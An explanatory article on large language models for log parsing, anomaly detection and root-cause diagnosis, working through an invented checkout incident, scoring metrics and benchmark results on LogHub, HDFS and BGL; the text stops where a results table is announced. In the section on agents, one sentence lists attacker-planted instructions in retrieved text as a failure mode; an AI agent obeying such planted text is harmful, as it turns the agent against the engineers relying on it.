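# Large language models for log parsing, anomaly detection and fault diagnosis: how reliable they are and how they are tested

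## Logs, the three tasks and the terms used

Computer systems write logs, which record line by line what a program is doing. Engineers read them to spot problems and find their causes. In recent years, researchers and companies have used large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, for parts of this work. It divides into three tasks. Log parsing turns raw lines into structured records, anomaly detection flags abnormal behaviour, and root-cause localisation identifies the component, and often the fault, behind a failure. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) covers 145 papers on language models and logs from 2020 to 2025, only a handful of them from before 2023.

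### An incident in six lines

Suppose an online shop runs a gateway that receives customers' requests, an orders service, and a payments service that talks to a database. One morning customers start to see an error page at the checkout. The incident is invented, and its logs are short:

```
10:02:11 INFO  payments  Reloaded pool.yaml: max connections now 5, previously 50
10:02:40 INFO  orders    Order 48213 received from 10.0.4.17
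10:02:42 WARN  payments  Waited 1900 ms for a database connection
10:02:45 WARN  payments  Waited 4800 ms for a database connection
10:02:45 ERROR orders    Order 48213 not charged: payments timed out after 5000 ms
10:02:45 ERROR gateway   POST /checkout returned 502
```

A log line is one message that a program writes while it runs, usually a timestamp, a severity level and some text. INFO marks routine events, WARN marks something odd, and ERROR marks a failure. The line from 10:02:11 points to the fault. Someone edited a settings file, and the payments service can now open only five database connections at once instead of fifty. Requests queue for a connection, the wait exceeds the five-second limit, and the checkout fails.

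Parsing separates the words that a developer typed into the source code from the values that the program filled in. The fixed words, with placeholders for the values, form the template. The two warnings from the payments service share the template `Waited <*> ms for a database connection`, with the values 1900 and 4800, so a parser should put them in one group. Engineers often have no access to the source code, so the parser has to infer templates from the lines alone, and it cannot simply treat every number as a value. In the gateway's line, 502 is a standard web code for a failed reply. Replacing it with a placeholder gives `POST /checkout returned <*>`, which would also be the template of every successful checkout. Ma and colleagues count well-known error codes among the numbers that belong in the template.

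Anomaly detection means deciding whether a line, or more often a group of lines called a window, shows abnormal behaviour. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in a survey of language models in IT operations, describe fixed windows, which follow one another, sliding windows, which overlap, and session windows, which collect the lines that share an identifier. A fixed window for the minute from 10:02 holds all six lines of the incident, while a session window for order 48213 holds only two, the receipt and the failed charge. A detector could rightly flag the session window, but that window does not include the edit to the settings file.

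For root-cause localisation, the right answer is that the payments service had the wrong connection limit from 10:02:11. *LLM4Log* describes the usual output as a ranked list of suspected causes with supporting evidence. According to *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025), detection picks out individual lines that are often unrelated, whereas root-cause analysis looks for the smallest set of related lines that explains the failure, and some of those lines may describe normal behaviour. The settings line is an example, because services reload their settings all the time. A detector that looks for odd lines could well miss it and flag the two warnings and two errors, which are all consequences of the wrong limit.

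### Telemetry, volume and the older methods

Logs are one part of telemetry, which is everything a system records about itself. The *Signals* page in the documentation for OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting telemetry, defines a log as a recording of an event, a metric as a measurement captured at runtime, and a trace as the path of a request through an application. In the shop, a metric might show open database connections stuck at five. A trace of the failed order would run from the gateway through orders to payments, with nearly all of the five seconds spent in payments. Engineers usually combine the three where they have them, but *A Survey on Automated Log Analysis for Reliability Engineering* (He, He and Lyu, 2020) points out that logs are often the only runtime record that exists.

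*Drain* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) puts the output of a large service at 120 to 200 million log lines an hour. At that rate, the six lines from the shop's incident would sit among two or three million others from the same minute, and no one could find them by reading. *DeLog* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Volcano Engine, the cloud business of ByteDance, now generates hundreds of petabytes of logs a day. Lines in four of its production logs averaged about 1,260 to 2,290 characters, against 86 to 139 in four public collections that researchers commonly use to test their methods.

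Engineers used to rely on keyword search and hand-written rules (He, Zhu and colleagues, *Experience Report*, 2016). A rule is typically a regular expression, a pattern that matches text of a certain shape. These patterns go out of date quickly because developers keep adding logging statements. *An Evaluation Study on Log Parsing and Its Use in Log Mining* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) cites up to thousands of new statements a month in Google's systems.

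Drain, a parser that companies such as IBM have adopted, learns templates as the lines arrive. It strips out obvious values with a few simple patterns, then sorts each line by its number of words and its opening words, which leaves a short list of candidate groups. For each candidate, it computes the share of positions where the line and the group's template have the same word. When the shop's second warning arrives, six of its seven words match the stored text "Waited 1900 ms for a database connection", a similarity of 6/7, or 0.86. If the best score reaches a preset threshold, Drain adds the line to that group and puts a wildcard where the words differ. If not, it starts a new group. Drain does not use the meaning of the words. Its sorting step assumes that lines from one template have the same length, and Yu and colleagues report that this assumption does not hold for modern production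 logs.

Older detectors use the templates. One family counts how often each template occurs in a window and flags windows whose counts are far from the usual pattern. Another learns the order of events. According to *LogRouter* (2026), DeepLog does this with an LSTM, a neural network that processes a series one item at a time, and LogBERT does it with BERT, an early and fairly small language model. LogBERT trains only on normal sequences, and events it predicts badly raise the anomaly score. These detectors handle drift poorly. Drift is the change in a system's logs over time as people update its software and settings. If a developer rewords the shop's warning as "Pool wait 1900 ms", an unknown event replaces a familiar one in the sequence, though nothing is wrong. Zhang and colleagues write that even minor changes to a system can make such models much worse, so operators have to retrain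 them often.

### Ways of using a language model

Language models are attractive for log work mainly because they are trained on a great deal of technical text and can treat "Pool wait" and "Waited for a database connection" as two wordings of one event. Engineers use them in about six ways, and real systems often combine these.

The simplest way to use a language model is a plain prompt, which contains only an instruction and some log lines. Le and Zhang tried this for parsing in 2023 by giving ChatGPT individual lines and asking for the templates (described in Beck, Landauer and colleagues, 2025, *System Log Parsing with Large Language Models*). A prompt with examples adds a few solved cases, such as three payments log lines with their correct templates. The model follows the pattern without any change to its internal weights, which researchers call in-context learning. This takes little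 effort to set up, but the results depend heavily on which examples are used, so some parsers choose new ones for every line.

With retrieval, a search program finds relevant material and adds it to the prompt before the model answers. The material might include past incidents, similar windows from normal days, or pages from a runbook (an organisation's written instructions for known problems). For the shop, it might fetch last spring's report on a shortage of database connections. The report would help if the cause was the same, but if last spring's shortage came from a surge of customers and this one did not, it could lead the model to the wrong diagnosis.

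Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on labelled logs. This makes its output format more consistent and allows engineers to use a smaller, cheaper model. Someone has to label the logs, and the training may need repeating if the logs drift.

An agent works in steps, calling tools and reading the results before it answers. Starting from the alarm, it might search the payments logs for the preceding ten minutes, request the connection metric, and look up recent edits to settings files before naming a cause. Most of the millions of log lines never enter the prompt, but the answer takes longer and more can go wrong. *LLM4Log* lists failed tool calls, mistakes that carry over from one step to the next, and instructions that an attacker has planted in text the agent retrieves.

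The last way is to have a small model screen cases for a large one, which reduces cost. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) calculated that sending 200 million lines an hour to GPT-4, at ten tokens (word fragments) a line, would cost $60,000 an hour for the input alone. That price is old and cheaper models exist, but ten tokens is also far too few for lines as long as ByteDance's. In their system, *AdaptiveLog*, a small fine-tuned model answers first, and a large one sees only the cases where the small model's estimated uncertainty is high. This cut the cost of the large model by 73% compared with sending it everything, and gave better results. However, the large model never sees the cases that the small model gets wrong with confidence.

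Parsers can do the screening with ordinary statistics. If a warning recurs thousands of times with different waiting times, comparing the copies shows which word varies, but a settings line that appears once has nothing to be compared with. *CelerLog* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) sends only these isolated lines to a language model. On 14 public datasets, it made 86% to 91% fewer model calls than other parsers built on language models, and its parallel version ran up to 1.5 times as fast as Drain. *DeepParse* (2026) matches lines against patterns that a language model has produced, which is nearly 100 times as fast as running a large model on each line. According to *On Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Automated Log Parsing* (2026), how often a model has to run matters at production scale, as well as whether it can parse a line. However, if a parser stores a wrong template for reuse, every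 later line that matches it will be parsed wrongly too.

### Precision, recall and F1

Say the shop's detector judges 1,000 windows in a day. Ten contain a real fault. The detector raises sixteen alarms, and eight of them are real. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, here 8/16, or 0.50. Recall is the share of real faults that the detector catches, here 8/10, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

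F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.80 / 1.30 = 0.62

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by raising an alarm on everything. Because faults are rare, the share of correct verdicts is 99% both for this detector and for one that never raises an alarm, which makes that measure useless here. F1 counts a false alarm and a missed fault as equally bad, although they are not equally bad for the shop. Parsers are also scored on correct grouping and correct template text, and root-cause studies often score whether the true component is among the first few suspects.

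### What a wrong answer costs

In parsing, the harm done by a mis-grouped event depends on which event it is. In a 2016 evaluation, He and colleagues ran one anomaly detector on more than 11 million lines from a distributed file system, with 16,838 known anomalies, and changed only the parser. Two of the parsers had similar accuracy, 0.83 and 0.87, and the detector caught nearly the same number of real anomalies with each. But it raised 7,515 false alarms with the first and 413 with the second. They attribute this to the detector's sensitivity to a few critical events, which means that a small difference in overall accuracy can hide a large difference in errors on those events. Even with perfect templates, the detector raised 278 false alarms and missed more than 5,600 anomalies because of its own limitations.

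That result comes from one detector on one system, and later work is less clear-cut. *Token Interdependency Parsing (Tipping)* (2024) describes past findings on whether parsing accuracy affects detection as mixed, and *Impact of Log Parsing on Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection* (2023) observes that the literature had largely assumed it does. The 2023 paper takes up a more useful idea, distinguishability, which is whether normal and abnormal sequences still look different after parsing. A parser that replaces the shop's 502 code with a placeholder can parse nearly every other line correctly and still make a failed checkout look like a successful one.

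In anomaly detection, engineers spend time checking false alarms. At five minutes each, the 7,515 false alarms would take about 626 hours. When the detector misses a fault, any damage continues until somebody notices the failure by other means, and an investigation that waits for an alarm does not begin.

A wrong root cause leads engineers to repair the wrong thing. Both warnings in the shop's log mention the database, so a model could plausibly give the database as the cause. Restarting it would disconnect every service, and the checkout would still fail because the limit of five is still in the settings file. Naming the right component for the wrong reason does not help much either. If the model's diagnosis is that the payments service has crashed, restarting that service loads the same settings file with the same limit.

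Before acting on the answer "payments service, wrong connection limit, since 10:02:11" without repeating the investigation, the shop's engineer would need to know how often the model is right about failures with an established cause, on logs as long and changeable as her own. She would also need to know whether the model examined the settings line, whether a second run would give the same answer, and how often its wrong answers are just as definite. An F1 score from a public log collection is some evidence, but it concerns other systems and, usually, an easier task.

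## Log parsers tested on labelled log collections

Parsing is the easiest of the three tasks to test, because people can write down the right answers beforehand. Researchers label each line in a sample of a real system's logs with its correct template, run a parser over the lines and count how often its output matches the labels. Most of this work uses LogHub, a family of public logs. Beck and colleagues found it in 25 of the 29 papers on language-model parsers that they reviewed.

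### How a parser avoids calling the model

*LILAC* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes LILAC, a parser that learns from a few labelled log lines. *Stronger, Cheaper and Demonstration-Free Log Parsing with LLMs* (Xiao, Le and Zhang, 2024) describes LogBatcher, which needs no labels. Both parsers store the templates they already have in a cache and call a language model only when a line fits none of them.

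LILAC starts with 32 hand-labelled log lines. To get a varied set, it groups old logs by their most frequent words and their punctuation, then picks lines from across the groups. Suppose the shop's first warning arrives, "Waited 1900 ms for a database connection", and the cache is empty. LILAC builds a prompt from an instruction, the three labelled lines most similar to the warning, and the warning. The most similar example goes last because models tend to give more weight to text near the end of a prompt. The model returns `Waited <*> ms for a database connection`, and LILAC stores this template in a tree with one word at each level. When the second warning arrives, its words follow the same path, the placeholder matches 4800, and LILAC assigns the template without calling the model.

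The model sees one line at a time, so it can mistake a value for a fixed word. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a login message in which the model takes the user name "admin" as fixed text. The next user's login does not match the stored template, and the model produces a second template for the same event. LILAC therefore compares each new template with the stored ones that begin in the same way. It computes

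similarity = 2 × (words in the longest common subsequence) / (total words in both templates)

and merges the two if the result exceeds 0.8, putting a placeholder where they differ. The merge repairs the login message, but it can also erase a difference that matters. Take `Payment for order <*> from customer <*> succeeded` and the same template ending in `failed`. Seven of the eight words agree, so the similarity is 14/16, or 0.875. Under the published rule LILAC would merge them.

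LogBatcher needs no labels because it shows the model several lines at once. It masks obvious values such as numbers and addresses, gives rare words more weight than common ones, and clusters lines with similar wording. It handles the largest clusters first and the lines that fit no cluster last, when the cache may already hold their templates. From each cluster it picks up to ten unmatched lines that differ from each other as much as possible. It would send the shop's two warnings together, which would show that the number varies. LogBatcher then checks the model's template against every line in the cluster and returns any lines that do not fit to the queue as a new cluster. When Xiao and colleagues sent single lines instead of batches, the share of lines parsed entirely correctly fell from 0.895 to 0.724.

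A labelled example can also make parsing worse. GPT-3.5 correctly parsed a log line from Spark, a data-processing system, when given no examples, but parsed it incorrectly after one correct but unhelpful example.

The cache keeps the number of model calls low because systems write millions of lines from a small set of templates. The 14 data sets in LogHub-2.0, the largest version of the collection, average 3.6 million lines each. LILAC made about 280 model calls per data set, more than the average of 249 true templates, because some of its templates were wrong and later lines did not match them. Its runs took 570 seconds on average, and Drain's took 425. Zhong, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *LogParser-LLM*, report an average of 272.5 calls on the same logs with a similar design.

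The saving is largest for logs with few templates. The LogHub-2.0 data set from HDFS, a distributed file system, has 11.2 million lines but only 46 templates. LogBatcher parsed it with about 50 calls and 11,646 tokens, which cost less than one cent at GPT-3.5's price of $0.50 per million tokens. Sending every line separately would cost roughly $680, assuming the 121 tokens per line that Xiao and colleagues use in a cost example. DivLog, an earlier parser, works line by line. On data sets of 2,000 lines, it used an average of 469,000 tokens, compared with 24,000 for LILAC and 11,700 for LogBatcher. Beck and colleagues caution that a system with very many templates, or with templates that change at every update, may still need too many calls.

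A cache also makes the output more consistent. When Jiang and colleagues added theirs to LogPPT, a parser built on a small fine-tuned model, the parser's score for grouping lines correctly rose from 61.2% to 90.8%.

### Four scores for the same ten lines

Ma and colleagues illustrate parsing with two messages from Hadoop, a system that processes large data sets on many machines. The correct templates are `Jetty bound to port <*>` and `Web app <*> started at <*>`. Suppose a test consists of eight lines of the first kind and two that read "Web app /mapreduce started at" followed by a port number. A parser gets the Jetty template right, but because "/mapreduce" appears in both of the other lines, it keeps that as fixed text and produces `Web app /mapreduce started at <*>`.

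Grouping accuracy is the share of log lines that the parser groups with all the other lines that have the same true template, and with no others. The wording of the parser's template does not affect the score. Here the parser puts the eight Jetty lines in one group and the two web app lines in another, so the score is 1.0.

Parsing accuracy, which some papers call message-level accuracy, is the share of lines in which the parser correctly classifies every word as fixed or variable. The parser gets the two web app lines wrong, so the score is 0.8.

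The F1 of template accuracy counts templates instead of lines. Precision is the share of the parser's templates that are correct, and recall is the share of the true templates that the parser found. The parser produced two templates and one is correct, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5.

Normalised edit distance measures how closely a parser's template matches the correct one. It counts the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other, and scales the count so that 1 means identical. Turning "/mapreduce" into a placeholder takes ten edits in a template of 33 characters, which gives 0.70 for the web app lines. The average over all ten lines is 0.94.

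A different mistake changes the order of the scores. Suppose another parser gets the web app lines right but keeps the port number as fixed text in one of the eight Jetty lines. Only one line is wrong, so parsing accuracy is 0.9. The parser produces three templates, including both true ones, so the template F1 is 0.8. Grouping accuracy is only 0.2, because the Jetty group is missing one line, so all eight Jetty lines count as wrongly grouped.

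The scores can differ much more on real logs. On LogHub-2.0's logs from a health app, Drain's grouping accuracy was 86.2%, but its F1 for groups, which counts groups instead of lines, was 1.0%. Jiang and colleagues say such gaps arise because templates vary widely in frequency, so a parser can handle the few very common ones correctly and still produce a long list of redundant or wrong ones. That list would be useless to an engineer looking for unusual events. Zhong and colleagues add that rare templates, such as error messages, have little effect on scores based on lines.

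### LogHub and its labels

The original LogHub test sets contain 2,000 lines from each of 16 systems, including Hadoop, Windows, Android and the web server Apache. Zhu and colleagues labelled them by hand. The number of templates ranges from 6 for Apache to 341 for Mac. In 2022 Khan and colleagues published corrected labels, because the originals were inconsistent in style. One of the changes replaced the fixed words "true" and "false" with placeholders (Astekin, Hort and Moonen, 2024, *A Comparative Study on Large Language Models for Log Parsing*). The corrections reduced the total number of templates from 1,363 to 1,354.

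LogHub-2.0 contains more than 50 million lines and, according to *MicLog* (2026), 3,488 templates. On this larger collection, LILAC scored 92.7% on grouping accuracy, 84.2% on parsing accuracy and 81.0% on template F1, while Drain scored 84.3%, 46.8% and 28.2% on the same measures. Beck and colleagues note that the labels in LogHub-2.0 follow the original style, not the corrected one, so a score on one version does not apply to another.

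Even corrected labels depend on someone's choice of what to treat as fixed text. The shop's orders service logs "Order 48213 not charged: payments timed out after 5000 ms". The word "payments" could reasonably be read as fixed text or as a value, since other services might time out too, but only one reading matches a benchmark's label. Zhong and colleagues call this the granularity of parsing and argue that benchmark labels are not a definitive standard. They propose a score that counts the fewest changes needed to turn one parser's result into another, such as merging two groups or switching a word from fixed to variable.

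The LogParser-LLM results suggest that granularity accounts for a good part of the measured error. Without labelled lines, LogParser-LLM beat the best earlier parsers by 48.3% on the F1 for groups and by 32.0% on the F1 for templates. With 32 labelled lines from each system, the margins rose to 56.8% and 69.7%. The examples helped much more with the exact text of templates than with grouping, as one would expect if they mainly showed the model how the annotators had separated words from values.

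### Seven parsers under one set-up

Papers on parsers differ in their labels, metrics, models and settings, so their results are hard to compare. Beck and colleagues reran seven language-model parsers and five older ones three times each under the same set-up. They used the 16 corrected LogHub datasets and a new one of their own. Their main results use GPT-3.5, and the table shows the averages for six of the twelve parsers.

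| Parser | Language model | Grouping accuracy | Parsing accuracy | Template F1 | Normalised edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogBatcher | yes | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| LILAC, 4 labelled examples | yes | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| SelfLog | yes | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| DivLog, 4 labelled examples | yes | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| Brain | no | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
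| Drain | no | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.82 |

Only LogBatcher and LILAC clearly beat the older parsers. LLM-TD and LogPrompt, which are not in the table, scored 0.41 and 0.10 on grouping, far below Drain. DivLog classified every word correctly in more lines than Drain did but grouped lines much worse. Jiang and colleagues describe a likely cause. A model that reads lines one by one may treat a user name as fixed in one line and as a value in the next, which splits the group. Some of the low scores may also reflect the published code, since several parsers needed repairs and SelfLog ran without the database of past examples its design relies on.

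The paper that introduced DivLog reported a parsing accuracy of 98.1%, but in the replay by Beck and colleagues it scored 0.54 with two labelled examples and 0.57 with four. However, the two tests differed in several ways. The DivLog paper used the original LogHub labels, while Beck and colleagues used the corrected labels plus their new data set. They also added a simple cache and a step that tidies repeated placeholders, both of which probably helped DivLog slightly.

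The replay differs most from DivLog's own tests in the labelled lines it used. According to Beck and colleagues, DivLog's own tests had labels for a large share of each system's templates, and its selection method picked those lines to be as varied as possible. The replay gave DivLog two or four lines drawn at random. When more templates are labelled, the prompt more often contains the correct answer for the line being parsed. Xiao and colleagues gave DivLog 32 labelled lines per system, showed it three at a time, and measured 0.839. The 98.1% result therefore required a good deal of labelling, and an engineer who labelled for only a few minutes would get results like the replay's.

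LogBatcher held up far better. Its paper reported 0.972 on grouping and 0.895 on parsing. Without the new data set, LogBatcher's averages in the replay are 0.97 and 0.88, so nearly all of its apparent drop comes from that set.

The new set contains 2,000 audit logs, which record user actions and system activity. Beck and colleagues labelled them with eight templates in the style of the corrected LogHub. LogBatcher scored 0.00 on parsing accuracy and 0.27 on grouping accuracy. All five older parsers also scored 0.00 on parsing accuracy, even though the researchers had tuned their settings on the same logs. LILAC, given four labelled examples, scored 0.78 on parsing and 1.00 on grouping.

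LogBatcher's templates resembled the correct ones, with a normalised edit distance of 0.77, but every line's template contained an error and the groups were mostly wrong too. A parser with a strong average can therefore do very badly on an unfamiliar kind of log, and a few labels can help a lot. LILAC's advantage here is partly due to the small number of templates, though. Four labelled lines, each with a different template, reveal half of the eight templates. For a system with 300 templates, they would reveal just over 1%.

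All of these figures come from an earlier generation of models. Besides GPT-3.5, Beck and colleagues tested CodeLlama, with 7 billion parameters (the internal values adjusted in training), and DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion. CodeLlama did worst, but GPT-3.5 slightly outperformed the much larger DeepSeek R1 on every score except parsing accuracy. With LogPrompt, DeepSeek R1 produced long reasoning instead of the requested format, so the parser could extract almost nothing from its output. Astekin and colleagues had found that CodeLlama got 10% more templates right than GPT-3.5 on a test with one line per template. In that generation, a larger model did not reliably make a better parser, and the design around the model mattered more.

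It is unclear whether this still holds for the models of late 2026. Current models follow formatting instructions much better, which would probably help the parsers that failed because their models did not follow them. Current models may also need fewer examples. But even a better model has no way to determine which of two reasonable templates an annotator chose.

The test data has changed less than the models. *DeepParse* still uses the corrected sets of 2,000 lines, because the parsers it is compared with used them. *SCOPE* (2026), *VarParser* (2026) and *MicLog* use LogHub-2.0, and SCOPE and MicLog both use LILAC as a baseline. This makes it easier to compare new parsers with old ones, but it also means that 2026 models are tested on logs and labels that have been on the public web for years.

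### Whether the models have seen the answers

Language models learn from text on the web, where LogHub is published. A model that has read the labelled files might recall a template instead of working it out, and we could learn little from its score about how it would do on the shop's logs. This is a form of leakage, in which test information reaches a method before the test. *Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models in Software Engineering* (2025) notes that researchers cannot inspect the training data of many models, and that the problem affects every benchmark in IT operations.

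Most parser papers dismiss the risk of memorisation with one of two arguments. The first is that scores drop when the prompt contains no examples. LILAC's parsing accuracy fell from 84.2% to 62.6% without them, and Jiang and colleagues infer that the model had probably not memorised the templates. *Log Parsing using LLMs with Self-Generated In-Context Learning and Self-Correction* (2024) makes the same argument. The inference is weak, because if examples teach the model how the annotators label, removing them would lower the score whether or not the model had seen the logs. LILAC's 62.6% is also well above Drain's 46.8%. Xiao and colleagues repeat the argument in defence of LogBatcher, even though it reached 0.895 on the smaller sets with no labelled examples.

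The second argument is that the model's training data predates the labels. The labels of LogHub-2.0 came out in August 2023, and *LibreLog* (2024) points out that the training data of its model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, ends in March 2023. The model therefore cannot have trained on the new labels, but it may have trained on the log lines, which come from the older LogHub, or on the labels that Zhu and colleagues had published for 2,000 lines per system. The argument does not work for models trained on text from 2024 or later.

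Beck and colleagues tested for memorisation directly by asking CodeLlama and DeepSeek R1 to write out exact lines from the LogHub repository, and then exact templates. Neither model produced a match. This is some evidence against word-for-word memory, but the test was small and did not include GPT-3.5, the model used for their main results. A model that cannot reproduce a file on request may still use what it learned from that file to produce the correct template for one of its lines.

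The audit logs do not settle whether the model had memorized LogHub either. Drain has no training data to memorize, and it also fell to 0.00 on these logs, so their format is enough to explain LogBatcher's fall from 0.88 to 0.00, though memorization could produce the same drop. A better test would use logs that were recorded and labelled after the model's training ended and that are about as hard for Drain to parse as the LogHub sets. If the language-model parser still did much worse on the new logs, memorization would be the likely reason.

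Researchers' familiarity with a log collection can raise a parser's scores even when no model has memorised the logs. Beck and colleagues observe that, after years of use, researchers know which patterns and settings suit each LogHub set. The parser Lemur reached 0.996 on grouping, but it needed a log format, regular expressions and four other tuned settings for every data set. Beck and colleagues also cite two studies in which many leading parsers did well on LogHub and poorly on other logs. The shop's engineer would start with none of those settings, so her first results would probably fall short of the published ones.

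### From parsing errors to missed anomalies

*Log-based Anomaly Detection Without Log Parsing* (2021) describes two ways that parsing errors can mislead an anomaly detector. If a parser keeps a variable value as fixed text, it splits one event into several, and ordinary activity can look new. If it replaces an important word with a placeholder, it merges several events into one. In the paper's example, Drain gave the same template, `machine check *`, to "machine check enable", which is normal, and "machine check interrupt", which signals an anomaly.

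The harm a parsing error does depends on the detector. Beck and colleagues note that DeepLog uses only the identity of each event. If a parser keeps "/mapreduce" as fixed text in every line where it occurs, the error does not affect DeepLog, because the lines are still grouped correctly. Grouping accuracy is therefore more relevant for such a detector, while parsing accuracy matters more for methods that use the text or values.

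*Impact of Log Parsing on Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection* criticises earlier work for comparing detectors on the output of different parsers without measuring how accurate those parsers were. It adds that if parser accuracy turned out to be unrelated to detection accuracy, engineers would have no reason to use the existing parsing scores to choose a parser for anomaly detection.

Some parsers are designed to prevent the worst merges. According to Beck and colleagues, AdaParser revises a template when text it treated as a variable value contains a word linked to exceptions, failures or interrupts. That rule would keep "interrupt" in the machine check message. It would also keep the shop's failed payments from being merged with other payments, if the word list included "failed".

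## Anomaly detectors tested on labelled logs

Researchers test anomaly detectors much as they test parsers, on old logs in which people have already marked the faults. On one widely used log, several detectors reach an F1 of 0.98 or more. Some of the same detectors do far worse on other logs, and even on the same log scores drop when researchers split the training and test data differently.

### How the detectors decide

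DeepLog, from 2017, was the first deep-learning method for this task, according to *A Comprehensive Study of Machine Learning Techniques for Log-Based Anomaly Detection* (2023). It trains only on normal sequences of templates and learns to predict the next template from the ones before it. In the shop, "Order received" nearly always leads to "Order charged" and sometimes to "Order cancelled". DeepLog ranks the possible next templates by likelihood and accepts any of the top few. The failed checkout goes from "Order received" to "Order not charged", which is not among them, so DeepLog flags the session.

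LogBERT hides some of the events in a sequence at random and predicts each one from the events on both sides. In *LogBERT* (2021), a hidden event counts as a miss if it is not among the g most likely candidates, and a sequence with more than r misses is classed as anomalous. Researchers tune g and r on a separate set of logs. *Log-based Anomaly Detection of Enterprise Software* (2023) describes another training goal that pulls normal sequences close together in the model's internal representation, so that abnormal ones should fall outside the cluster. The threshold r matters for short sessions. With r set to 1, LogBERT would not flag the shop's failed order if "Order not charged" were its only miss.

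Both detectors check whether an event is among the expected ones, and pay no attention to how often it happens. Suppose that on a normal day 1% of orders wait for a database connection, and that DeepLog's list has room for this event. If every order starts to wait, each step is still on the list and DeepLog stays silent. Talukdar, Sarwat and Yoo (2026), in *LogCDM*, prove that any detector with this kind of rule has the same blind spot. Their own detector, LogCDM, adds a statistic that compares frequencies. For each event, it computes

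drift = sum over possible next events of (observed share − normal share)² / normal share

and then averages the results, giving more weight to events that occur often. If 2% of the shop's orders wait instead of 1%, the drift after "Order received" is 0.01²/0.01 + 0.01²/0.99, or about 0.01. If all of them wait, it is 0.99²/0.01 + 0.99²/0.99, which is 99. LogCDM combines this number with two others, the surprise of a small next-event model and the distance between a graph of the window's steps and a graph of normal ones. It learns how to weigh the three from labelled windows.

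*LogLLM* (Guan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes language models to classify log sequences as normal or anomalous. It replaces obvious values with a placeholder, then uses BERT to turn each line into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the line's meaning. A small connecting layer converts these vectors into a form that Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, can take as input. Llama's input consists of a short introduction, the vectors, and a question about whether the sequence is normal or anomalous. A window of 100 lines therefore takes up 100 positions in the input instead of thousands. Training needs labelled examples of both normal and anomalous sequences. Because faults are rare, Guan and colleagues repeat the faulty windows until they make up 30% of the training data.

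A plain prompt needs no training, but the model has to judge each line or window from general knowledge, which may not match local practice. *FAME* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a line in a supercomputer's log that was marked FATAL but meant only that a user's program was too large to load. The operators labelled that line as normal.

Retrieval can show a language model some of what is normal for a particular system. *RAGLog* (Pan, Wong and Yuan, 2023) stores normal log lines, retrieves those most like each new line, and asks a language model whether the new line fits with them. For the shop's warning of a 1,900 ms wait, the search might return normal waits of 20 and 40 ms, and the model would have to recognise that 1,900 ms is too long. *Memory-Augmented Log Analysis with Phi-4-mini* (2025) points out that engineers must refresh the store as the logs change. LogRAG,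 another retrieval-based detector, also compares suspicious lines with known anomalies. If it finds no similar anomaly, it classes the line as normal, so it can miss a new kind of fault (*LLM-based event log analysis techniques* (2025)).

Some systems pass only doubtful cases to the more compute-intensive step. In CoLA, a small neural network classifies each session and passes the uncertain ones to a fine-tuned Llama 3. EnrichLog, the system in *Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion* (2025), uses one language model for both steps. The model first classifies each line without added context, then rechecks those it labelled anomalous or uncertain using retrieved background. Like AdaptiveLog, both systems can miss confident mistakes made in the first step.

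### The logs behind the scores

Many of the language-model detectors that Ma and colleagues review were tested on the HDFS and BGL logs, and Thunderbird is also common. All three logs are much older than the models now tested on them.

HDFS, the file-system log from the parser tests, comes from data-processing jobs on more than 200 rented Amazon machines. Xu and colleagues published it in 2009. Its lines belong to 575,061 blocks of stored data, and each block has a single label. By Guan and colleagues' count, 16,838 blocks (2.93%) are anomalous. BGL comes from Blue Gene/L, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and has lines from 2005. Each of its 4,747,963 lines was labelled by hand, 348,460 of them (7.34%) as anomalous. Thunderbird, from a supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories, has more than 200 million lines, also labelled by hand. Oliner and Stearley published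 both supercomputer logs in 2007.

Researchers can test a detector on individual lines if the lines are labelled. If only blocks are labelled, they have to test it on whole blocks, because a normal line inside a faulty block would otherwise count as an anomaly (*Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (2026)). Researchers often split BGL and Thunderbird into windows and label a window faulty if it contains at least one faulty line, which makes faults look more common. In the 10 million Thunderbird lines that Guan and colleagues used, 0.049% of the lines are faulty, compared with 0.87% of the 100-line windows.

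Test data drawn from Thunderbird can also differ widely. Guan and colleagues tested on 20,000 windows, of which 29 were faulty. Wang and colleagues used 5 million lines, 7.6% of them faulty, and scored each line separately. Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, drew five-line windows from the first two million lines so that half the windows were faulty. An F1 score from one of these tests is a poor guide to how the same detector would score in another.

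### Random and chronological splits

Suppose the shop's connection fault lasts 20 minutes and fills 20 one-minute windows that look nearly alike. If researchers shuffle all windows and use 80% for training, about 16 of the 20 go into the training set and four into the test set. The detector can then recognise those four without learning much about faults in general. A chronological split, which trains on earlier logs and tests on later ones, usually keeps the whole incident on one side. It is also closer to real use, where a detector is trained on past logs and applied to new ones.

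Talukdar and colleagues tested LogCDM with both random and chronological splits of the data. On HDFS, its F1 fell from 0.984 with the random split to 0.930 with the chronological one. On BGL, it fell from 0.965 to 0.870, and the share of alarms that were false more than tripled, from 3.5% to 12.5%.

Guan and colleagues compared LogLLM with twelve other detectors, using a random split for HDFS and chronological splits for the other datasets. The table gives F1 scores for LogLLM, six of those twelve detectors, and LogCDM, which Talukdar and colleagues tested under nearly the same conditions. NeuralLog is a classifier that uses BERT to encode raw log lines, the CNN is a small neural network, LogLLaMA fine-tunes Llama 2 to predict normal events, and EagerLog retrieves similar cases for a language model.

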